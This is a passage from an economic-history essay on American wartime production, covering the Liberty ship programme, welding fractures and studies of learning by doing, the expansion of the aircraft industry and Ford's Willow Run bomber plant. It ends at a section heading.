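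The ordinary averages have the same flaw in a milder form. As yards did more of the work before laying the keel, building times fell even where the amount of work did not. Labour hours measure efficiency better, and they fell less. At the four largest yards, the last Liberty ship took 27 to 50 per cent of the labour hours of the first, but only 10 to 18 per cent of the building time.

### An old design for a new industry

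The Commission had about a month to choose a ship. On 4 January 1941 its technical staff learned they had four days to prepare an American alternative to the British design. They drew a hull with straighter lines, so that yards would have fewer plates to heat and bend. Most of the shipbuilders who saw it on 8 January thought it would be easier to build than the British ship. William Francis Gibbs, whose firm was already redrawing the British plans for American yards, warned that changing the design would cause delay. Others answered that faster deliveries later might make up for a slower start.

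Howard Vickery, Land's deputy, chose the British ship. He reasoned that the extra bending it required would add only a little labour, and that nobody knew how the new hull would behave at sea. Its drawings were also almost ready to use. He put starting production sooner ahead of reaching peak output sooner, and with 200 ships due by the end of 1942 that was probably right.

American engineers regarded the British engine as archaic. It was a triple-expansion steam engine, in which the same steam drives pistons in three successive cylinders, and shipbuilders had first fitted one around 1880. It gave the ship a speed of only 11 knots, while the Commission's own standard ships could do 15. But the navy needed all the modern turbines and gears that American factories could make. Almost any heavy engineering firm could build the old engine, and some had last done so around 1920. Many older seagoing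 engineers also knew how to run it. An Ohio company signed a contract for 60 engines in January 1941 and delivered the first in July and the last on 1 January 1942.

The design needed much more detailed drawings before people who had never built ships could use it. British yards left much to the judgment of experienced craftsmen, so their drawings often omitted details such as the clearance between a shaft and its bearing. For the main engine alone, 80 British working plans became about 550 American ones. Parts from different makers then fitted each other so well that repair crews could move a piston from a California engine to one built on the East Coast without machining.

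Simplifying the rest of the ship saved time too. The American Bureau of Shipping recommended cutting the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27, which made steel easier to order. The early specification left out mechanical ventilation, the fire detection system and the emergency diesel generator. Officials told Congress that the result was a "five-year" vessel that might have no use after the war. The Commission kept adding equipment and ordered several variants, but the hull and engine stayed the same.

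### Welding, cranes and new workers

Traditional yards joined steel plates with rivets. The American yards mostly welded them, partly because they could not have found enough riveters. Most of the new workers needed training anyway, and Industrial Scenery's *WWII Liberty Ships* (2017) points out that yards might as well teach them welding, the newer trade.

Welding did not save labour at first. The British mission reported that a welded ship needed less steel than a riveted one but more labour. British yards put about 336,000 hours of direct labour into a ship of this type. The first American and Canadian ships took about 600,000 hours, and after 20 ships the figure was still 510,000. The Richmond yard eventually reduced it to 375,000. That was still more labour per ship than the old British yards used, and Richmond's speed came from having far more people and equipment at work on each hull.

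Welding also made it practical to build large sections away from the slipway. Steel entered most yards on the inland side and passed through a prefabrication area, where workers made it into sections such as bulkheads and lengths of double bottom. They could turn these so the joints faced upwards, which made hand welding easier and allowed automatic welding machines to be used. Rails or cranes then carried the sections to the slipway. According to Thompson, the yard usually laid the next keel within 24 hours of a launch.

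The time each hull spent on the slipway limited a yard's output. At 60 days per hull, a yard can launch six ships a year from each slipway. That was the Commission's target in January 1942, and it would have raised output per slipway by half. At 20 days per hull, a yard can launch 18, which the Oregon yard achieved in 1943. Prefabrication moved work off the slipway to places where yards could add land and cranes more easily.

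Splitting up the work also suited people with no experience of ships, because someone who made the same few welds on the same section every day could be useful long before learning the whole trade. Kaiser hired many women and minority workers, and set up a health care system for his workers and their families. Bethlehem-Fairfield, which did not exist before February 1941, employed 27,000 people, according to the Zerotech Blog (2017). The publisher's description of Lane's *Ships for Victory* (2001), the standard history of the programme, gives a total labour force of 640,000. Kaiser's own yards built nearly 1,500 ships, about a quarter of the wartime total, according to Macmillan's *Shipyards in Wartime*.

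Experienced people were much harder to find. In December 1940 Land put "managerial brains" first in his list of probable bottlenecks, followed by naval architects, foremen and skilled tradesmen. Choosing a simple ship reduced the need for tradesmen but not for foremen, since thousands of beginners need more supervision than craftsmen. Housing also ran short. Richmond grew from about 24,000 people in 1940 to around 100,000 during the war, and Kaiser had to build Vanport, a new town near Portland, for some 40,000.

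### The Higgins yard

In early 1942 the Commission gave Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans builder of landing craft, a contract for a new kind of yard, in which ships would move along four parallel assembly lines, each about a mile long with 11 stations. Higgins expected to deliver 195 ships in 1943. The Commission thought the plan had only an even chance of working, but it was desperate for slipways.

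Within months the Maritime Commission had too many yards, because building times were falling so fast that the existing ones could use all the steel it was likely to get. In late June Roosevelt asked for another 3.4 million tons of shipping in 1943, and the War Production Board, the navy and the Commission argued over where the steel would come from. They kept the earlier total of 24 million tons for 1942 and 1943. In July the Commission cancelled the Higgins yard, which was the least complete of the new projects and had a rising estimated cost.

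By then the Commission had already spent or committed about $30 million, according to Hansen (1943), a socialist journalist. He quotes an account of families who had sold their homes elsewhere to move to New Orleans. Higgins blamed rival shipbuilders in the Northeast and took his case to Congress. Several committees investigated and found no evidence of a conspiracy, and the Commission had figures to prove the steel shortage.

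The main limit on shipbuilding changed from slipways to steel in about five months, less time than anyone needed to build a shipyard. Ordering the yard in early 1942 was a reasonable response to the shortage of slipways, but the yard could not have produced a ship before the steel shortage mattered more.

### Ships that broke in two

On 16 January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* split across its deck and down both sides while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. People heard the noise at least a mile away. Ten other ships had already suffered fractures serious enough to sink or endanger them, but this one happened in full view of a city. By June 1946, according to Thompson, 103 Liberty ships had suffered at least one fracture that serious and another 291 had suffered lesser ones. Together these were about 15 per cent of all the Liberties built.

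Suspicion first fell on the welders. A senior War Production Board official toured the yards and found poor supervision, poor workmanship and some fraud. Bonuses for fast work encouraged a trick called slugging, in which a welder dropped unmelted metal rods into a joint and welded over them. At Calship, some unskilled workers had got friends or relatives to take their welding tests.

Thompson compared Calship's labour and fracture records and found that ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Of the yard's 306 ordinary Liberties, 63 cracked. As direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the estimated chance of a fracture rose from almost zero to nearly one in three. Changes to the hull design in the spring of 1943 reduced that chance to about one in ten. Thompson allowed for the date and each ship's length of service, but ships built in fewer hours may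 also have differed in their steel or in how workers assembled them, so the link alone doesn't prove that careless work caused the cracks.

Metallurgists later put more of the blame on the steel. All such steel turns brittle when it is cold enough, and Industrial Scenery reports that some of the plants supplying the programme made steel that turned brittle at too high a temperature. A crack in a riveted ship stopped at the edge of a plate, but welding joined the plates into one continuous piece of metal, so a crack could run right round the hull. If the metallurgists were right, perfect welding would not have saved every ship, although the Coast Guard did find defective welds in the *Schenectady*. The greater risk was adopting welding on a huge scale before anyone knew how the steel would behave.

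The authorities had openly accepted lower quality, though nobody intended that particular risk. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping told its inspectors and the yards that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than full durability. Submarines were sinking hundreds of ships every few months, so it is hard to call that priority wrong.

### Learning, equipment and risk

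Economists long treated the Liberty programme as an unusually clean test of learning, because each yard built the same ship repeatedly. In 1945 Allen Searle found that every doubling of a yard's total output cut labour hours per ship by 12 to 24 per cent. Leonard Rapping's 1965 study used more careful statistics and also found a strong effect of experience. But it measured capital by counting slipways, and most yards kept the same number throughout.

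Thompson found the missing investment figures in the National Archives. Calship's original 14 slipways and their supporting facilities cost about $9 million. By 1943 the Commission had approved nearly $18 million more, including $4.7 million to prepare the yard for Victory ships. This additional money was mostly for prefabrication buildings, larger cranes and welding equipment, so a count of slipways leaves out nearly all of it.

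He then estimated Rapping's equation for Calship in two ways. The first included the number of ships already built but not investment, and a doubling of that number was associated with about 23 per cent more output from the same labour and slipways. The second used cumulative investment instead, and a doubling of it was associated with about 27 per cent more output. The estimates are close because the two quantities rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. An economist who has data on only one of them will therefore attribute to it much of the other's effect.

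The 1997 working paper nevertheless estimates how much each cause contributed. It attributes the entire 45 per cent fall in hours per ship over the first twenty ships to the yard being unfinished. This was certainly a handicap. At South Portland in January 1942, workers were building four ships with only three of the seven planned cranes working. For the later ships, the paper estimates that each 1 per cent of extra capital cut the hours per ship by 1.6 per cent. Together with smaller allowances for quality, employment and night and weekend shifts, this leaves only about 5 per cent of the fall unexplained and, in the paper's words, "no room for learning by doing".

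That conclusion depends heavily on how Thompson set up the calculation. At Searle's rates, practice alone would cut labour hours by 42 to 69 per cent over the first twenty ships, so the observed 45 per cent fall is about as consistent with learning as with an unfinished yard. To correct for errors in his capital figures, Thompson also predicted capital from the date and the number of ships already built. If experience did make workers faster, he would have counted that gain as an effect of capital. The estimate is also suspiciously large, because it implies that doubling the yard's equipment would cut the labour needed to build a ship by two thirds.

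He has better evidence that equipment mattered and that managers did not just learn what to buy from experience. The big investments followed new orders. On 16 January 1942, for example, Calship got a contract for 109 more ships and, the same day, approval for a larger prefabrication plant. Four of the more productive yards averaged 41 tons of crane capacity per slipway, against 27 tons at three less productive ones. But of these seven yards, Bethlehem-Fairfield had spent the most on machinery per slipway, and it was still in the less productive group. Vickery also went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better, so some of the spending did result from experience.

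In the article published in 2001, Thompson replaced this flat denial with the weaker claim that estimates of learning depend on whether they account for investment. The archive figures support this claim much better, since they show that earlier studies left out something important, but not that experience was worthless.

Researchers have also studied how quickly the yards forgot what they had learned. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, cites a 1990 estimate that shipyards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge every month, which would leave them with less than a sixth of it after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the archive data, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found a much lower rate that "may well be zero". kingcnut gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would still mean a loss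 of 31 to 52 per cent in a year. A low rate would make sense if much of the knowledge was in drawings, equipment and the layout of the yard, which remained when workers left.

Accepted risk explains the smallest part of the saving in labour. Thompson counted each serious fracture as two months of lost service and 150,000 hours of repair work, and even then the expected loss per ship, excluding sailors' lives, never exceeded 3 per cent of the labour in Calship's first ship. The rest of the saving came from some mixture of practice and equipment. About three fifths of the total fall in hours came during the first twenty ships, when the workers were newest and the yard least complete. The Commission did not need to know how much each contributed, because its whole investment in Calship came to about $80,000 for each Liberty ship the yard delivered, while the cost of a ship fell from $3.8 million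 to $2.7 million.

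## The expansion of the American aircraft industry

Aircraft manufacturers, like shipbuilders, began to expand with foreign money. In 1938 American companies built fewer than 4,000 aircraft, civil and military. Mechanics assembled each plane from the floor up, adjusting the parts to fit. An order for fifty counted as large, but that year Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed, a contract worth several times the company's annual sales.

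When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and France had ordered more than 1,500 American planes, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Most were trainers or ageing combat models. The war nearly ended the trade, because American law banned arms sales to countries at war. Congress lifted the ban in November, provided that buyers paid cash and collected the goods in their own ships.

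In March 1940 Britain and France asked to buy the newest American combat aircraft. Selling them meant the US Army Air Corps would wait longer for its own. Its commander, General Henry Arnold, agreed because foreign orders would enlarge the factories and because the buyers promised to report how the planes performed in combat.

Britain and France paid for new factory capacity as well as planes. By the end of June 1940 they had committed $72 million to factory extensions and faster production, and Britain added another $51 million by February 1941. American capacity to build aircraft engines roughly quadrupled, mostly before the United States began its own large programme in June 1940. The official history suggests that this brought peak aircraft production forward by "as much as a year". The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is plausible for engines, since a new engine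 plant later took almost two years to reach full output. The $123 million was only about 3 per cent of what the United States later invested in aircraft plants, so it mattered mainly because it came early.

### Fifty thousand aircraft and a summer without contracts

On 16 May 1940, with German armies advancing through France, Roosevelt called for an air force of 50,000 planes and the capacity to build that many every year. American companies had built about 50,000 aircraft since the Wright brothers' first flight. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history, no responsible officer in the War Department had suggested such a figure. The army and navy hurriedly divided the total between them before they knew which types they wanted. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, had joined a new government commission to oversee production and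 kept asking the officers how many "pieces" they wanted.

Knudsen predicted that industry would need two and a half years to build 50,000 planes. Output figures suggest that it reached that total by late summer 1942, a few months early, although about two fifths of those planes were trainers.

The first obstacle was a 1934 law that limited profit on aircraft contracts. By June 1940 the limit was 12 per cent of cost. On 28 June Congress lowered it to 8 per cent, and manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They argued that nobody could estimate the cost of mass-producing new models accurately enough to accept such a thin margin.

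The companies also worried about tax. Suppose a company spent $10 million on a factory and could deduct 5 per cent of the cost from its taxable profits each year. If military orders stopped after five years, it would have deducted $2.5 million. It would still own a factory that nobody needed, with $7.5 million left to deduct from profits it might never make. The companies therefore wanted to deduct the whole cost within five years, or sooner if the emergency ended sooner.

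While Congress debated how to limit profits, the government ordered few planes. By 20 August it had signed contracts for only 343 combat aircraft in 100 days. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had ordered only 33. Many people thought the industry was holding out for higher profits, but Knudsen's commission and the armed services had considerable sympathy for the manufacturers. In early October Congress replaced the fixed limit on profits with a tax on excess profits and allowed companies to write off new plants over five years. By the end of the month the Air Corps had contracts for more than 18,000 planes.

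The dispute delayed contracts by over three months but probably delayed factory expansion by less. The main manufacturers agreed at the end of July to start expanding, and in mid-August the War Department let them buy tools and materials before they had contracts. Officials had hoped for 12,899 military aircraft between July 1940 and March 1941, but companies built 6,933. Little of that shortfall can be due to the summer's delay, because few aircraft ordered in July would have been ready by March. Boeing, for example, took 14 months to deliver the first B-17s from its July order.

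### The Defense Plant Corporation

Even with the new tax rules, many companies and banks would not take the remaining risk of building factories for a war that the United States had not entered, so the government took on most of that risk. A company that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the lending agency that had turned down the early rubber programme. Under another arrangement, the company borrowed the money and the government repaid the full cost within five years, then took ownership unless the company wanted to buy the plant.

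The most common solution was simpler. The Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the lending agency, paid for the factory and leased it to a private company to run. The government kept ownership, so it would be left with the empty building if orders stopped.

By February 1941 federal money for new aircraft plants was almost ten times private investment. From 1940 to 1945 the government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, mostly through the Defense Plant Corporation. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history, puts the cost of the whole aircraft programme at almost $45 billion. By funding these plants, the government removed the industry's main financial obstacle for less than a tenth of the programme's cost.

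### How long a factory took

Builders put up some factory buildings in as little as 30 days. Producing aircraft in them took much longer, partly because machinery and equipment accounted for 61 per cent of the army's spending on plant, and buildings for only 35 per cent. The table gives average times for plants sponsored by the Army Air Forces, the successor to the Air Corps.

| Type of project | Average months to full operation |
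|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switching a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 |

A new assembly plant took 18 months on average to deliver its first acceptable aircraft and another 13 to reach full operation. The slowest projects took three and a half years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. Through 1942 the programme relied on older plants with new extensions. Twelve prewar plants, greatly enlarged, produced more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944.

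Some of the delay came from changes in what the government wanted. Roosevelt approved two new bomber plants in November 1940. In December officials decided they needed four, with car companies making many of the parts. They signed the construction contracts in February and March 1941, then enlarged the plans for at least two plants that spring after the president asked for 500 heavy bombers a month. In December 1942 Arnold told his staff that all four plants were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less.

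Converting car factories to make aircraft engines saved little time, because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new building took to construct. Car companies had also resisted giving up their own products. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, of the car workers' union, proposed that they use idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. The companies replied that they could convert only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools, yet by June 1942 about 66 per cent were doing war work. Reuther was closer to being right about how many tools could be converted, but not all of that work was on aircraft, and the air forces were short of bombers rather than fighters. His plan also relied on freezing the designs of 1940, which soon became outdated.

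No car company would switch its existing plants to war production while its competitors went on selling cars. The government removed that problem by banning civilian car production in early 1942, and the industry finished most of its conversion by June. It went on to build more than half of all American aircraft engines. Among the car companies, only Ford, at its Willow Run bomber plant, and a division of General Motors assembled complete aircraft on a large scale.

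Public money could also pay for a factory that produced almost nothing. The Army Air Forces spent more than $23 million on a New Orleans plant for Higgins Aircraft, another venture of Andrew Higgins, whose shipyard the Maritime Commission had cancelled. The plant delivered two transport planes before the war ended.

### Machine tools, aluminium and managers

In 1940 the aircraft industry bought more machine tools than the car industry for the first time, but still could not get enough. The Martin company expected to have its Omaha bomber plant fully equipped by 1 January 1942, but on that date it had half the tools it needed. The United States was also sending tools abroad, including 18,000 for British aircraft factories in 1942. By the end of that year American aircraft plants had most of the tools they needed, and by the middle of 1943 the country had a substantial surplus of them.

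Aluminium, which had caused some delays from the beginning, then became the main worry. In 1940 a single company, Alcoa, made all the country's primary aluminium. The Air Corps relied largely on Alcoa's figures for its first plans, and its estimates proved far too low. More metal did not always help, because aircraft needed forgings, tubes and high-strength sheet, and the plants that made these could be the limit. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, protested that the navy was still using aluminium for soda fountains and lockers.

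The aluminium shortage was mostly over by the summer of 1943. Better ways of shaping the metal helped end it, and *The Production Record* also credits the Controlled Materials Plan. By the end of the year the government was cancelling new plants. It cut too far, and aluminium ran short again in early 1945. The army then sent 1,000 soldiers to work in Alcoa's Tennessee plant for 90 days.

Officials disagreed over how much the metal shortage mattered. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt that poor management was the main reason for late deliveries. The Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. War Production Board officials accused manufacturers of hoarding and ordering the wrong things at the wrong time. Both sides could have been right, since a company that hoards metal creates a shortage for others.

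Management was under strain. The five largest airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to a postwar study quoted in the official history, the time needed to build larger management teams was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

The two largest engine makers expanded in different ways, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much outside managers could help. Wright preferred to run new plants itself, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs to other companies, including Ford, Buick and Chevrolet. Between July 1940 and August 1945, Wright's own plants built about 136,000 engines and Pratt & Whitney's about 130,000. Including licensees, the totals were 219,000 for Wright and 339,000 for Pratt & Whitney. Pratt & Whitney and its licensees also produced more horsepower from 1942 onwards,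 a measure that accounts for differences in engine size.

The industry grew from about 100,000 employees in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, including subcontractors. From the second half of 1943 officials feared that it would run out of workers. The general shortage was less serious than they expected, partly because the government cut its aircraft programmes in 1944. Skilled workers and supervisors were harder to find. In 1943 the Army Air Forces released some soldiers to work in a Wright engine plant.

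### New workers and outside suppliers

The industry could grow so quickly because it split skilled jobs into simple tasks that newly trained workers could do, a practice called labour dilution. The shipyards did the same with welding. Aircraft engineers also changed the tools. Hanging a rivet gun from a counterweight, for example, made it lighter to handle and let one person do a job that had taken two.

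Managers who had been reluctant to hire women came to depend on them, and women eventually made up about 40 per cent of the workforce. Companies also hired many more Black workers. So many workers left that in 1942 the manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase employment by 1,000. The jobs took little time to learn, which made this turnover easier to manage.

Monthly output per employee rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. If those figures count only the main contractors' employees, some of the rise came from work they subcontracted. But the labour needed to build individual models also fell sharply, even with subcontracted work included. Each Republic P-47 fighter took 22,200 hours of labour in January 1943 and 9,100 a year later.

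The large aircraft companies at first avoided subcontracting because they feared training future competitors, and many small firms were unwilling to give up civilian work. Both changed their minds in 1941, as the aircraft companies took on more orders than they could handle and small firms found that a military contract was the best way to get scarce metal. Subcontractors eventually produced about 30 per cent of airframe weight. Some manufacturers complained that supervising subcontractors took as much management as doing the work themselves, and one survey found subcontracting more useful for large sections of an aircraft than for small parts.

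### Finished planes that were not ready to fight

Mass production works best when the design stays the same, so manufacturers asked the government to freeze its models. The army tried to, but combat kept revealing faults, and a plane for the Arctic needed different equipment from one for the desert. Stopping the assembly line for every change would have reduced aircraft output too much.

Factories kept building standard models, and from January 1942 the new planes went to modification centres, where mechanics added guns, armour, radios or fuel tanks. The manufacturers were too busy to run all the centres, so the army turned to the airlines, which already had maintenance shops. Twenty-eight centres operated at one time or another. At their peak they employed more than 45,000 people, between 3 and 4 per cent of the number working for the main aircraft contractors at the end of 1943.

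Changing a finished plane was inefficient. In one case mechanics spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. But the modification centres let the factories keep running, and by the summer of 1944 output was high enough for the army to move more of the changes back to the assembly lines.

Official output figures counted a plane when the armed services accepted it, even if it still needed this work. The figures also gave companies an incentive to neglect spare parts. In 1939 Arnold spent all his available money on complete planes, expecting Congress to pay for spares soon, but the money took more than a year to arrive. Manufacturers also sometimes made fewer parts to keep up their deliveries of planes. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. In August 1943 it was still willing to give up as many as 200 new B-24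 bombers to get spares for those already in service.

### Output by number and by weight

The number of aircraft also does not reflect a large change in their size. Trainers were almost half of the military aircraft built in 1941 but only 8 per cent in 1944. Airframe weight is therefore a better measure of output. The weights below include spare parts.

| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Annual multiplier | Heavy bombers |
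|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – | 25 | – | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90 | 3.7 | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 315 | 3.5 | 2,576 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 759 | 2.4 | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101 | 1.5 | 16,045 |

American aircraft production rose 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight between 1940 and 1944. From 1939 to 1944, production by weight rose about 64-fold, doubling every ten months on average.

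The industry still missed Roosevelt's later targets. In January 1942 he asked for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. Companies delivered about 80 per cent of the first figure and 69 per cent of the second. Monthly production peaked at 9,113 in March 1944, 46 months after his original call for 50,000. It then declined because the armed services needed fewer aircraft.

These lead times would have been longer without existing designs. Designers had started work on eleven of the Army Air Forces' twelve main combat types by July 1940 and on the twelfth by January 1941. The five types begun after 1938 took an average of about three years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft. At that pace, a design started when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor would have reached its 500th aircraft around December 1944.

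### Did more orders make plants more productive?

More workers and floor space account for much of the growth. Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space in the airframe industry both rose about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft rose 3.5-fold. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) asked whether demand itself caused some of the remaining increase.

Earlier studies of learning compared a plant's productivity with how many aircraft it had built. This comparison could not establish which caused the other, because officials had good reason to give more orders to plants that were already efficient. In a working-paper version, Ilzetzki (2023) found that production lines with more accumulated output had usually been more productive during the previous year too. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore have come from how officials chose plants.

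The data come from monthly reports that aircraft manufacturers had to send to the army. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Manufacturers reported the hours of labour that went into the last aircraft each plant delivered that month, including work on sections made elsewhere. They also reported floor space and the number of people working on each shift. Ilzetzki used these figures to calculate total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital.

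To isolate the effect of demand, he used changes in military strategy, which had little to do with how well any particular factory was run. After Pearl Harbor the air forces wanted more bombers. In 1943 heavy losses showed that bombers needed fighter escorts, so orders for fighters rose again.

Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. For a plant making a particular fighter, he predicted demand from the number of fighters that all the other production lines delivered that month. The prediction leaves out orders that the plant won because it was unusually good. He then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

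growth in output per hour over the next year = *β* × predicted demand + controls

Productivity and demand are in logarithms, so *β* is the percentage rise in productivity that follows a 1 per cent rise in demand. The controls account for permanent differences between production lines, anything that affected all lines in a given month, and each line's output in the previous six months.

In the online appendix to the published article, Ilzetzki estimates *β* at about 0.5 after twelve months for both output per hour and total factor productivity, with a margin of error for output per hour from about 0.25 to 0.76. Earlier estimates of the effect were lower, at about a third of 1 per cent in the 2023 paper and 0.2 per cent in slides from 2021. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

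The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method. A simple comparison that uses each line's actual output gives an effect of only 0.03 per cent. If officials had always favoured efficient plants, that comparison should have overstated the effect. Ilzetzki suggests that officials may sometimes have done the opposite and moved work to areas with more available labour but less productive plants.

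Ilzetzki also found that productivity responded more to demand in plants with little spare capacity. He measured capacity use by comparing the hours people worked with the hours they would have worked if the busiest shift had run around the clock. For each extra 1 per cent of demand, productivity rose by about 0.5 per cent in the more heavily used half of the plants and about 0.27 per cent in the rest. A plant that runs one shift can meet a large order by adding another, while a plant that already runs several has more to gain from reorganising its work. He found that when demand rose, the busier plants sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to limit absences. He has weaker evidence, from newspapers and company reports, that they were also quicker to adopt assembly-line methods.

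Even the busy plants were some way from a physical limit. In the typical plant, capacity use peaked at 52 per cent of the round-the-clock maximum in late 1942. The busier plants were on average more than twice as old as the less busy ones, so age might explain their response. The result holds after allowing for age, but the method then predicts demand only weakly, so this is a poor test.

Falling quality is another possible explanation. No quality-control records survive to settle the question directly, so Ilzetzki looked at the modification centres, which also repaired faults. If plants had saved labour by doing careless work, the centres that modified their aircraft should have needed more staff as productivity rose. He found no such link, although he could match only a few centres to a single plant.

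The study is good evidence that demand can make a working factory more productive, but it does not measure how quickly a country can open new factories. It excludes production lines that built fewer than 100 aircraft or operated for less than six months, so it would leave out a failure like the Higgins aircraft plant. It also compares plants with one another, so it cannot show how much the whole industry gained from the war.

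### Experience and the passage of time

Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the wartime fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend. They could not have separated the two so well in peacetime, because experience and time rise together. If the total number of aircraft a company has built doubles every year and its costs fall by 20 per cent a year, the cause might be the doubling of experience or better tools and methods that would have arrived anyway.

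Now suppose that orders fall and the total grows by only 10 per cent in the following year. If costs still fall by 20 per cent, time is the better explanation. If they hardly fall, experience is. The wartime rise and fall in orders gave many such comparisons. In simplified form, the method estimates

log of cost = *a* − *b* × log of total output − *c* × time

where *a* is the starting level, *b* measures the effect of experience and *c* the steady fall over time. Lafond and colleagues had 152 monthly series of labour figures as well as the unit costs, and they also analysed price indices for ten categories of military contract.

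Researchers could treat wartime orders as largely independent of cost because the armed services bought what they needed to fight. This assumption is more convincing for total orders than for the choice between two similar products, where a cheaper or faster supplier might have won more business. Ilzetzki designed his method to deal with that problem.

Lafond and colleagues give the example of a Ford armoured car, whose production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling, which they take as a sign that total experience mattered more than the current rate of production. Mishina, by contrast, found that productivity in building the B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when production was scaled down, but Lafond and colleagues report that this finding does not hold across their data. For a single vehicle,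 learning from experience would look much the same as steady improvement over time, so telling them apart depends on comparing many products. Costs fell steeply with experience for some products and less for others, so the even split between experience and time is a poor guide to any one product.

The half they attribute to time might not have happened in peacetime. During the war, former rivals built each other's aircraft, and car makers taught the aircraft industry about mass production. Improvements that spread to every plant at once would appear in the figures as an effect of time, even if wartime demand had caused them. Ilzetzki's comparison of plants within the same month leaves out these shared gains. Both studies may therefore understate how much the war raised productivity.

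## Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford went further into aircraft work than any other car company. At Willow Run, on farmland west of Detroit, it set out to build one B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber, every hour. The plant became the most cited example of fast industrial conversion, but it took more than three years to reach that rate, and for much of that time officials thought it was failing.

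The government at first asked Ford only for bomber parts. In late 1940 the Air Corps wanted 100 B-24s a month on top of what the plane's designer, Consolidated Aircraft, planned to build in San Diego. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Ford was to make 100 "knock-down" sets of parts a month. Consolidated would assemble half of them at a new plant in Fort Worth, and Douglas the other half in Tulsa.

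Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, was dismayed by how Consolidated assembled its bombers in San Diego. Workers did the final assembly outdoors on a steel frame that warped in the heat, so they had to adjust each plane individually. Sorensen doubted that precisely made Ford parts would fit. According to Johnstone's *Second Source Manufacturing* (2023), Sorensen went back to his hotel and sketched overnight a factory that would build bombers the way Ford built cars. In the spring of 1941 officials enlarged the planned plant by about 200 per cent, to produce 150 sets of parts and 200 complete aircraft a month.

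Ford was an attractive partner because it had perfected the moving assembly line and had built passenger planes in the 1920s. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online exhibit by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, adds that a privately owned company could move faster than one with public shareholders.

### Dates and output

Peterson's *Chronology* (2013) dates the army's letters of intent to 21 February 1941 and the ground-breaking to 18 April, although the museum says construction began in March. Builders finished the main building in sections and closed off the completed parts with plywood partitions, so some of the plant was in production by September 1941. The plant produced its first B-24 on 10 September 1942. Majerczyk says in *Overcoming Fear* that 30,000 workers had produced the first one by May, but Peterson counts only 22,435 employees in June, so the September date is more credible.

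The lead time to the first aircraft was almost 19 months, close to the average of 18 for a new assembly plant. Yet *The Production Record* says that Ford started production later than most other airframe makers. Many of those makers were extending plants that were already operating. Ford also took unusually long to go from the first plane to large numbers. Meanwhile, Consolidated had to send sets of parts from San Diego so that the Fort Worth and Tulsa plants had something to assemble.

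The table combines the museum's monthly figures with two running totals. The plant reached its 1,000th bomber on 3 November 1943, and History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* gives a total of 1,315 complete aircraft by the end of that year.

| Period | B-24s built | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 1942 | 56 | 15 |
| January 1943 | 37 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 | 70 |
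| March 1943 | 96 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 | 146 |
| May to 3 November 1943 | 595 | 97 |
| 4 November to December 1943 | 315 | 165 |
| April 1944 | 453 | 453 |

The museum's figures seem to contradict its statement that output climbed steadily through 1943. If the plant had built 405 bombers by the end of April and 1,000 by early November, it averaged fewer than 100 a month in between. The early monthly figures may include sets of parts, which would make the later drop look larger than it was. Output may also have slowed because of the B-24H, a new version with a gun turret in the nose and many structural changes, which Ford began delivering in late June.

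The date of the peak is also uncertain. According to Peterson and the museum's page on the *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, Ford was building a bomber every 63 minutes in March 1944. The museum's longer exhibit gives April, when workers built 453 planes in 468 hours. History of War gives a peak of 428 planes in August. The lead time to peak output was therefore 37 to 42 months. The 63-minute rate counts only working hours. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so counting all hours, a bomber left about every 95 minutes.

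Ford built 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 sets of parts before production ended in June 1945. About four fifths of the complete planes came in 1944 and 1945. The company was planning for 650 a month when the government cut its orders in favour of the larger B-29.

### Thousands of drawings and discarded tools

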